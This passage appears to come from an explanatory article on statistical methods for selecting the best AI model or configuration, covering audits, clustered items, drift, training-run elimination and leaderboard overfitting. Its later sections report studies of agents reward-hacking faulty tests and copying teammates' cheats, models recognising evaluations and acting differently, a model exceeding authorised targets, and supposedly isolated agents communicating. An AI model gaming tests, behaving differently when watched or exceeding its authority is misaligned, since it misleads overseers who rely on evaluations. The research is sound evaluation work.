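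The two impossibility results hold for any number of trials, so they apply to a fixed budget as well. The correction also carries over, because it is unbiased for any number of trials fixed in advance. The stopping rule and its error guarantee don't. With a fixed budget, the natural replacement is to run an elimination rule on the corrected averages, although Ao and colleagues did not test this. (The winner's corrected average will still tend to be too high, for reasons that a later section explains.)

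Sparse audits make early elimination riskier. After the first phase of Successive Rejects, when each candidate has had 225 trials, D scores higher than A about 1% of the time if the grades are correct. With judge scores and random audits of 10% of the answers, this rises to about 16%, because only about 22 of each candidate's answers have been audited. A developer who relies on audits should use fewer, longer stages and wait for the audit results before dropping a candidate.

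### One label for several candidates

An audit needs fewer human labels when the task has a correct answer, such as the right category for a customer's question, because one label can be used to grade every candidate's answer. The November revision includes an experiment with 385 banking questions and four configurations (two models with two prompts each). Their accuracies ranged from 86% to 95%. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the questions, so only labels for the other 47 could affect the comparison.

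Ao and colleagues measured how many labels were needed to choose, with 95% confidence, a configuration within one percentage point of the best. Labelling questions at random took 222 labels on average, and labelling only the questions on which the configurations disagreed took 28. A more elaborate rule, which also used the configurations' confidence scores, took 24. Almost all of the saving came from skipping the questions on which the configurations agreed, and this step requires no judge.

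This doesn't work for essays or conversations, where a reviewer has to read each answer separately. Auditing all the candidates' answers to the same item can still help, because any mistake the judge makes equally about all of them cancels out when the candidates are compared.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge or a human can compare two answers and say which is better, instead of scoring one answer at a time. This method, called dueling feedback, produces win rates between pairs of candidates instead of pass rates. People often find comparing answers easier than scoring them consistently, according to Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*.

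For tasks with a clear pass or fail, the comparison should allow ties. With a correlation of 0.6, A and B get the same result on about 413 of 500 shared items. If the judge has to pick a winner and breaks these ties at random, A wins 51.5% of the comparisons on average, and the chance of choosing B is about 25%, compared with 5% when ties are allowed.

Win rates don't always produce a ranking. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more than half the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even a consistent judge can produce such a cycle. Suppose three candidates produce answers of the following quality on three equally common types of task.

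| | Task type 1 | Task type 2 | Task type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate Y | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Candidate Z | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

X beats Y on two of the three types, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The candidates are equally good on average, but each comparison records only which candidate won, not by how much.

Gharat and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one candidate, called a Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. The remaining candidates may still form cycles. The existence of a Condorcet winner was the only structural assumption that held in all the real datasets they examined. In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all the other models.

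Their rule is for fixed confidence and accounts for what each candidate costs. To rule out a weak candidate, it uses the opponent that provides the most evidence per unit of cost, which need not be the best candidate. Suppose H wins 25% of its comparisons with A and 30% of those with C, and that an answer from A costs four units while answers from C and H cost one each. A comparison with A gives about 1.6 times as much evidence against H as one with C, but it costs 2.5 times as much, so C is the better opponent. They proved that their rule reaches the lowest possible expected cost as the permitted error rate approaches zero. Choosing opponents this way also seems useful under a fixed budget, but the guarantee doesn't apply there.

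If the top candidates form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and more comparisons will only measure the cycle more precisely. The developer then needs another definition of "best", such as the Borda winner, which is the candidate with the highest average win rate against the others. A Borda winner always exists, but which candidate it is can depend on the other candidates in the list. Suppose A beats both B and H 55% of the time, and B beats H 90% of the time. B has the highest average, 67.5% against 55% for A, because it beats H so often, but A wins if the developer removes H.

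Elimination can prevent this if the developer recalculates the win rates after each candidate is eliminated. The remaining candidates' win rates average 50%, and a Condorcet winner's is above 50%, so it can never be the lowest. Without noise, Successive Rejects will therefore keep a Condorcet winner to the end. Sequential Halving drops half of the candidates at once, so it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. If A beats each of seven rivals 51% of the time, and five of those rivals beat the other two 86% of the time and each other 50% of the time, A ranks sixth and is eliminated in the first round.

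## When trials influence one another or the test changes

The error rates so far assume that the 900 trials are independent measurements of a fixed pass rate. Real tests often break that assumption because items come in related groups, judges and tools change while a trial is running, agents copy each other's work, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A larger budget does little to fix these problems and sometimes makes the wrong choice more likely.

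### Items that come in groups

Ten reading questions about one passage tell a developer less than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage will probably get several answers wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) credits to Kish's work in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

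Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of score variance that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

Suppose A and B each answer a separate set of 900 items, in 90 groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 900 trials are equivalent to about 243 independent ones. The chance of ranking A and B in the wrong order rises from 8.5% to about 24%.

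| 900 items per candidate | Independent trials they are worth | Chance of confusing A with B |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 900 | 8.5% |
| 300 groups of 3 | 563 | 14% |
| 90 groups of 10 | 243 | 24% |
| 30 groups of 30 | 93 | 33% |

Writing more questions about the same 90 passages would hardly help. Even an unlimited number of questions would be equivalent to only 90/0.3 = 300 independent trials, which leaves a 21% chance of error. The remedy is to use more passages, with fewer questions about each.

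Grouping also makes early elimination riskier. In the first phase of Successive Rejects, D scores above A about 1% of the time if each candidate answers 225 unrelated items, but about 12% of the time if the items come in these groups of ten.

A developer can check whether grouping matters by calculating the standard error with and without an allowance for groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula and applies it to real scores from Anthropic's models. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The square of this ratio is the design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, so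 the 0.3 in the example is realistic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns of the same problem in safety tests, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the corrected standard error tends to be too small.

Repeated answers to one item also form a group. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives a within-group correlation of one third. Ten answers to one question are then worth 2.5 answers to different questions. Repeated judge scores can be worth even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Taking the majority of three scores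 from such a judge would help little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

The correction changes when all the candidates are tested on the same items. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers from four models to 120 prompts, and found that for comparing types of prompt, they gave only as much precision as 407 independent answers. But grouping the answers by prompt made comparisons between models more precise, because every model answered the same prompts and a hard prompt affected them all.

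When A and B are tested on shared items, grouping matters if the difference between their scores varies from group to group, as it will if A is better at legal passages and B at sports reports. With 900 shared items and a correlation of 0.6 between the candidates' scores, the chance of confusing A with B is 1.5% if the differences are independent. It rises to about 6% if the items come in groups of ten and the differences have a within-group correlation of 0.1. Miller gives a version of the formula for this case, and it is the right one for most comparisons of language models.

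### A test that changes midway

A provider may update the judge during a trial, a search tool may start to return different results, or Friday's users may want different things from Monday's. Such drift favours whichever candidate had more of its trials when scores ran higher.

Suppose the judge becomes more lenient halfway through, raising every measured pass rate by 0.10. A and B get 900 trials each, but an adaptive rule happens to run 600 of A's before the change and only 300 of B's. A's expected average is then 0.733 and B's is 0.737. B scores higher about 56% of the time, and running more trials in the same proportions would increase that percentage.

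The developer can prevent this problem by interleaving the trials, running them in blocks that each contain one trial of every remaining candidate in random order. The same proportion of each candidate's trials then comes before the change, so the extra leniency cancels out of the difference between candidates' scores. Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, point out that an ordinary randomised trial has this protection because it keeps each option's share of the trials constant, and that bandit rules lose it when they change the shares.

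Elimination rules can keep most of the protection if the developer interleaves the trials within each phase, because all the surviving candidates get the same number of trials in that phase. The batch version of Sequential Halving by Koyamada and colleagues instead completes one candidate's quota before starting the next one's, so it suits a test that stays fixed better than one that might drift.

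If the developer knows when the change happened, they can also correct for unbalanced data afterwards. In the example, A leads by 0.03 on average in each half, so averaging the two differences recovers the true gap. The chance of confusing A with B is then about 8.5%, compared with about 7% if the developer had interleaved the trials. This correction works only if both candidates had enough trials in both periods.

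The developer can easily detect a change in the judge by storing the answers and grading them again. If the judge graded the same 200 answers at the start and at the end, its extra leniency would change about 20 of them from fail to pass. Regrading all the finalists' answers in one session before choosing is safest. Changes in a tool or in the users are harder to detect, but running one frozen candidate throughout the trial gives a baseline.

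### When the ranking itself changes

Even with interleaving, an elimination rule can drop the best candidate early if drift affects candidates differently. Suppose A passes 55% of tasks during the first third of the trial and 77.5% after that, while the other candidates don't change. A's average is still 70%, the highest of the eight. Sequential Halving drops four candidates after the first third, including A about three times in four. An interleaved equal split would keep testing A and choose it about as often as it would without drift.

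Whether A is the right choice depends on why its rate changed. If weekday and weekend users differ, the average over a whole week is the right measure. If someone repaired a broken tool that only A uses, the developer should ignore the results from before the repair.

For recurring patterns, Qin and Russo propose a version of Thompson sampling that estimates how each candidate performs under each condition, such as a day of the week. It averages these estimates using the mix of conditions expected in deployment, then applies Thompson sampling to the averages. They simulated a week-long experiment with 100 users a day and effects that differed by day. An equal split, a cautious elimination rule and their own rule all found a nearly optimal option. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores the day, often failed to collect the necessary information, and so did a UCB rule, even though it took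 the day into account.

### What robustness to drift costs

In *Best of both worlds*, a corrected version, with machine-checked proofs, of their 2018 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) assume the worst possible drift. Before the first trial, an imaginary opponent fills in a table of every candidate's score at every moment. Each trial reveals one entry, and the best candidate is the one with the highest total. The opponent may know the rule, so it can easily defeat one that follows a predictable schedule or drops candidates early.

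Against such an opponent, choosing a candidate uniformly at random for each trial is close to optimal. The error depends on K divided by the square of the smallest gap, which is 8,889 in the running example. The corresponding measure for Successive Rejects with stable scores is H2, or 2,222. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues asked whether one rule could achieve the better rate when scores are stable and still be safe when they are not. They proved that this is impossible in general. A rule that remains safe can be only as good as a third measure allows,

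(1/smallest gap) × the largest value of i/gap(i),

where i is again the candidate's rank. For A to H, this also comes to 2,222, so in theory robustness costs nothing here apart from logarithmic factors. If C to H all had a pass rate of 0.64, H2 would stay the same but the third measure would double to 4,444. The largest possible increase is by a factor of √(K/2), which is 2 for eight candidates and about 7 for 100.

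They also propose a rule that comes close to this limit. It tests each candidate with a probability proportional to 1 for the current leader, 1/2 for the runner-up, 1/3 for the third, and so on. With eight candidates, the leader gets about 37% of the trials and the last gets about 5%. The rule never drops a candidate. To remain unbiased, it divides each score by the probability of that trial, the same correction that works for human audits.

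The correction adds a lot of noise at 4,000 trials. With uniform random sampling, each candidate gets 500 trials on average. If A gets 530, its corrected average rises by 6%, from 0.70 to 0.742, because the correction divides by the expected number of trials instead of the actual number. The table shows the effect of this noise when the scores are stable.

| Rule, 4,000 trials | Chance of confusing A with B |
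|---|---|
| Equal split in randomly ordered blocks | 15% |
| Uniform random choice, corrected scores | 28% |
| 1/rank rule, corrected scores, ranks correct from the start | 21% |
| Successive Rejects, final round | 8.5% |

Random blocks avoid the extra noise because they give every candidate exactly 500 trials. Each candidate's time within a block is still random, so its average remains unbiased under any drift that the opponent fixes in advance.

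Later work extends the theory to candidates with shared features, such as configurations that use the same model or prompt, where testing one also gives information about the others. Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, warn that rules built for stable scores can fail completely when scores drift. They prove that sampling candidates at random in suitable fixed proportions is optimal up to constants. But robustness may reduce performance less in practice than the worst case suggests. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-stationarity* (2023) reports two adaptive rules that did about as well as specialised rules when scores were stable, and consistently beat a naive fixed design when scores drifted.

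These rules are probably more protection than most trials need, because a developer's judge is not an opponent trying to hide the best candidate. Randomly ordered blocks, a long first stage and a final regrading should deal with most drift with little extra effort.

### Agents that copy one another

When candidates are agents that share a code repository, a memory or a chat, one candidate's run can change another's result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strong this effect can be in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty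 test pass.

Each agent worked in a private copy of the task. In the team conditions, it could also open a file of its teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

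The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

These differences could reverse a ranking. Suppose a developer compares GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 5.5 on such problems, counts accepted submissions as passes, and lets all the agents read one shared file. GPT-4.1's pass rate could rise from about 9% to about 86% because another agent left a cheat in the file, while Opus 5.5 would score zero because it followed the instructions. Running more trials in the same workspace would not correct the ranking, since it would only add more cheats to the file.

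In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% when the file showed it as accepted.

A developer can check for interference by running each candidate both in a clean environment and alongside the others, then comparing its scores. The remedy is to start every trial in a fresh environment with an empty history. Vaid's results suggest that this removes most of the carry-over. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.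 Developers should also check that the isolation works, because an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Testing agents in isolation is the wrong test if the adopted policy will work in teams, because a model that behaves well alone may not behave well with others. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work. For a policy that will work in teams, each trial should be a whole team in its own workspace, with the same candidate in every position.

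Even a large team counts as few independent trials. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No submission was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If results within a network have a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, and 256 agents count as about 19 independent ones. Running more teams therefore gives a developer more information than running larger ones.

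### Candidates that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. The test then measures how the model behaves when it detects an evaluation. Like a judge's bias, this difference in behavior affects the choice if it varies between candidates, and extra trials don't average it out.

Suppose policy A passes 70% of tasks whether or not it recognises a test. Policy B passes 67% in ordinary use but 75% when it recognises a test, which it does on 60% of the test items. B's measured pass rate is then 0.67 + 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.718. Although A is better in ordinary use, B scores higher about 80% of the time with 900 trials each, and more than 99% of the time with 9,000 each.

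The bias can also go the other way. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may deliberately underperform on a capability test, or behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. When a developer compares an old model with its successor, the successor is therefore likely to be better at recognising that it is being tested.

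The same may be true of checkpoints from a single training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A later checkpoint could outscore an earlier one partly for this reason.

How often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested unprompted less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

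A developer who knew which items each candidate recognised as a test could analyse those items separately. Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect this recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to check three families of detection methods, and none consistently did better than chance. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Developers therefore can't count on such methods yet.

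Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and the evidence on how often it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and others in which doing so had at most a small effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more direct intervention, in which suppressing the model's internal signals of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The size of the bias therefore probably depends on what the test measures. It seems more worrying for safety tests than for ordinary mathematics problems, where a model has less reason to hold back.

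A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how hard this is to resolve. *GPT-6 Astra*, published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a test of difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sampling noise could not plausibly explain a difference this large. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a headline test of this kind was easy to recognise. In at least half of the instances of that test, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

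This objection does not fully explain the result, because Astra also avoided the bait when it wrote nothing about grading. It may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test without writing so, and repeating the test would not show which. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

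The most useful remedy is to make the trials resemble deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if test tasks come from the same distribution as real ones, a task that makes a model suspect a test will also do so in deployment. The results then still represent how the model will behave. A developer can draw tasks from logs of real use and keep the usual system prompt, tools and formatting. Matching deployment is harder for rare, high-stakes situations, which a model may reasonably take for a test because it seldom meets them in practice.

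The developer should also measure how well each candidate recognises tests, by asking it afterwards to tell the trial transcripts from real ones. Li and colleagues found that the best questions to ask differ from model to model, and that using real transcripts from another model family can distort the result. If a candidate leads by 0.03 but also recognises many more of the tests, its lead does not establish that it will be better in use.

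## When candidates are added or keep training during the trial

The running example has a fixed list of eight candidates whose true pass rates don't change. In practice, a developer may choose among hundreds of prompts or training settings, compare models that are still training, or design new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored.

### Many candidates or many trials each

A longer list probably contains a better best candidate, but it leaves fewer trials for finding that candidate. Suppose true pass rates follow a bell curve around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the developer splits 4,000 trials equally among K candidates. The expected true rate of the candidate with the highest score is

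0.60 + E(K) × 0.05² / √(0.05² + 0.24/m),

where m = 4,000/K is the number of trials each, 0.24 is the variance of one pass/fail score, and E(K) is the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.42 for eight draws, 2.75 for 200).

| Candidates | Trials each | Expected true rate of the best candidate on the list | Expected true rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
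| 20 | 200 | 0.693 | 0.677 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.712 | 0.676 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.737 | 0.657 |

The developer gets a worse result with 200 candidates than with eight. A list of 200 probably contains an excellent candidate, but 20 trials each are too few to find it. With eight, the developer nearly always picks a good candidate, though the list is too short to contain an excellent one. Results vary little for lists of 20 to 50 candidates.

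Dropping weak candidates early makes long lists more useful. If the developer gives 50 candidates 40 trials each, then gives the best five another 400 each, the winner's expected true rate rises to about 0.69. Starting with 200 candidates at 10 trials each, then giving the best 20 another 100 each, also yields about 0.69. With a list of eight, the expected rate would be only 0.671 even with unlimited trials, so a developer who can generate candidates easily should usually test more than eight.

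Hwang and Park analyse this trade-off by separating two sources of error. Either no good candidate gets enough trials to be chosen, or one does but the rule still picks a worse one. They tested Box Thirding, their rule for very long lists, on 5,513 captions from a cartoon contest with a budget of 10,000 trials, fewer than two per caption. When they removed all noise from the scores, the equal split had the lowest regret because it considered the most captions, and Box Thirding came close. As they added noise, the equal split quickly got worse, while Box Thirding still did well. They recommend Box Thirding when the developer doesn't know how noisy the scores are.

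With a shorter list of 1,024 captions and 10,240 trials, Box Thirding had an average regret of 0.027, compared with 0.029 for ordinary Sequential Halving, which had the advantage of being given the budget in advance. A version of Sequential Halving that used more of its trials in the early rounds did better than both, with an average regret of 0.020.

Theorists also study the case where the supply of candidates is unlimited, called the infinitely-many-armed bandit problem. Each new candidate's true mean is a random draw from an unknown distribution, and the experimenter must decide how many candidates to draw as well as how to test them. The right number depends on how rare near-best candidates are. Suppose the chance that a new candidate's mean is within ε of the best possible mean is proportional to ε^β. The best of K candidates then falls short of that mean by an amount proportional to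 K^(−1/β). Doubling K halves the shortfall if β is 1, but reduces it by only 16% if β is 4. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) reports that a nearly optimal rule from 2015 has to estimate β before it starts, which limits its practical use.

### Dropping training runs early

When the candidates are training runs, the developer can evaluate each model partway through and stop the runs that look worst. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) treats this as a bandit problem in which each trial trains one run further and the goal is to find the run with the best final score. It applies Sequential Halving, usually called successive halving in this setting.

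The earlier theory relied on averages settling down at a known rate as trials accumulate. Here, the developer knows only that each run's score will eventually level off, not when. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that two runs are certain to be in their final order once each is within half the final gap of its own final score. They proved that successive halving finds the best of K runs if the total amount of training exceeds

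2 × log₂ K × the largest value of i × (1 + t(i)),

with log₂ K rounded up, where i is a run's final rank and t(i) is the training time after which every run is within half of gap(i) of its final score. This resembles the difficulty measure H2, with t(i) in place of 1/gap(i)².

Since t(i) is unknown, the developer can never rule out that a run is the best, however poor it looks. But successive halving has a fallback guarantee that the run it picks can't be much worse than the worst-case limit for an equal split with somewhat less training.

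Successive halving also needs few evaluations, which helps when each one is slow. For eight runs, it needs about 17 evaluations, compared with 36 for Successive Rejects, while UCB-type rules need one after every step. In a test with 100 settings for a classifier, successive halving reached the same error more than ten times faster in elapsed time than either an equal split or Successive Rejects.

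### A slow starter

Successive halving can drop the best run when learning curves cross. Suppose A to H are now training runs that end at their usual pass rates, and their scores have no noise. After t units of training, A's pass rate is 0.70 − 0.40 × exp(−t/20). The others approach their final rates four times as fast, so B's pass rate is 0.67 − 0.40 × exp(−t/5).

| Units of training | A | B | C | D and E | F |
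|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.546 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| 70 | 0.688 | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.550 |

With a budget of 240 units, successive halving trains all eight runs for 10 units, the best four for another 20, and the best two for another 40. A is only sixth after 10 units, so the rule drops it and eventually picks B. Grading more answers at each stage wouldn't help, because A really is worse at that point.

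An equal split of 240 units would also pick B, because A doesn't overtake B until each has had about 52 units. An equal split finds A with a total of about 415 units, while successive halving needs about 660 to keep A past the first cut. The theorem guarantees success at about 1,290. Early elimination therefore does worse than an equal split here, although it did better when the pass rates were fixed.

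Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, varying how long runs train before any are dropped. In an example where no run can train for more than 81 units, the first version starts 81 runs and makes its first cut after one unit. The next three start 27, 9 and 6 runs and make their first cuts after 3, 9 and 27 units. The last trains five runs for the full 81 units without dropping any.

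When Li and colleagues tuned a small network to recognize handwritten digits, the version with 27 runs did best, and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well. However, running all five versions takes about five times as much compute as running one. On two of three larger image datasets, the most aggressive version alone beat every other method, including Hyperband, so a developer who knows that early scores are informative needn't run the cautious versions.

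Hyperband draws new settings for each version, so it gives only partial protection to a slow starter. Of the 128 runs in the example, only five are safe from early elimination. If just one of the 128 is a slow starter, it has about a 4% chance of being among those five.

### Rising bandits

Another approach is to compare forecasts instead of current scores. In a rising bandit, a candidate's expected score increases each time the experimenter invests in it. The usual assumption is that the gains shrink over time, so that a candidate's future gain per unit can't exceed its latest one. That puts an upper limit on its final score:

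current score + remaining units × gain from the last unit.

Suppose the developer trains all eight runs for 30 units and plans to stop at 70. C has a score of 0.649 and gained 0.0002 in the last unit, so it can't exceed about 0.658, which is below B's current 0.669. The same calculation rules out D to H. A gained 0.0046 in its last unit, so it could reach up to about 0.79 and stays in. Training only A and B to 70 units brings the total to 320 units and shows that A is better, with less compute than either an equal split or successive halving would need.

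Noise makes it much harder to project a candidate's future gain. Suppose the developer estimates the gain over the last 10 units by testing the candidate on 500 items at the start and a different 500 at the end. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, and projecting the gain over the remaining 40 units multiplies that error by four, to about 0.12. Testing every checkpoint on the same items would reduce the error.

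Gains are also not guaranteed to shrink as training continues. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to reinforcement learning runs, and this curve accelerates at first when its steepness exceeds 1. A run in that phase could end well above the limit implied by shrinking gains.

A developer whose budget covers both training and testing must also decide when to train a candidate further and when to test it more. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection and Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gharat (2026) studies this choice for fine-tuning, where the best model before fine-tuning may not be the best after it. Preliminary analysis suggests that extra testing at intermediate stages can considerably reduce regret because testing uses much less of the budget than training, but the work doesn't yet include a full method or experiments.

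### Searching until something fits the test

So far, the candidates have not depended on the test results. A developer who looks at the scores and then designs a ninth candidate breaks this condition. Testing the new candidate on the items the others have already answered makes sense, because comparing candidates on the same items reduces noise. But if the developer designed it to fix failures on those items, its score on them will probably be too high.

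This can happen even if the developer sees only total scores. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions and someone submits 200 answer sheets filled in at random. About 100 of them score above 50% by luck. The person then makes a new sheet from the majority answer to each question among those 100. It scores about 64% on the test, but the same procedure would score about 50% on new questions. Picking the best of the 200 random sheets would give about 56% on the test. Choosing the best of a fixed list of k candidates on n test items inflates the winner's score by an amount that grows roughly as √(ln k/n), while a search that builds on earlier scores can inflate it by about √(k/n).

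Blum and Hardt described this attack in 2015 and proposed a defence called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if that score beats the best so far by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats the old best. Nearly all of the random sheets would then get the same reply, so the person couldn't tell which were above average. The error in the reported best score grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions, but it shrinks only as the cube root of the number of items. A step large enough to be safe with 500 items would also hide a real improvement of 0.03.

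The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses one set of items that the developer can study freely and one that stays hidden. If a candidate's averages on the two sets are close, the developer sees only the average from the open set. If they differ by more than a threshold, which suggests overfitting, the developer sees the hidden average with random noise added. Only replies of this second kind count against a limited allowance, so the hidden set can last for a very large number of submissions. With 500 items in each set, however, the two averages differ by about 0.03 through chance alone, so the threshold must be larger than that. Both methods are better at exposing false progress than at separating close rivals such as A and B.

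### What happened on a public leaderboard

The rankings on Chatbot Arena show how hard it is to separate these effects. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many unreleased models there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

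LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but a company that publishes only the better score still benefits from the noise. The two sides disagree about how large this benefit is. LMArena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that the benefit disappears as new votes arrive after release. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several unreleased versions, but a score based on pre-release votes now stays preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

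New votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but not one that is high because the model has adapted to the kind of question asked on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the win rate against a reference model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training data. Accuracy on the general benchmark MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

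LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but prompts do recur on the site, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Whether adapting to such prompts is a fault depends on the purpose, since a developer whose users resemble LMArena's would want it.

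### Automated researchers searching for training methods

Automated search makes this problem more pressing, because AI agents can propose hundreds of candidates in response to earlier scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They repeated these steps:

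1. An agent read the literature survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved,

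(new score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score),

and then took the geometric mean. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero, which made it hard to win by fitting a single test. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

Chen and colleagues kept two further checks out of the search. The first was a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. They then used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. The second was Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios and holds conversations with the target model. In this audit, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

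The best methods also outscored the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on the search benchmarks. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

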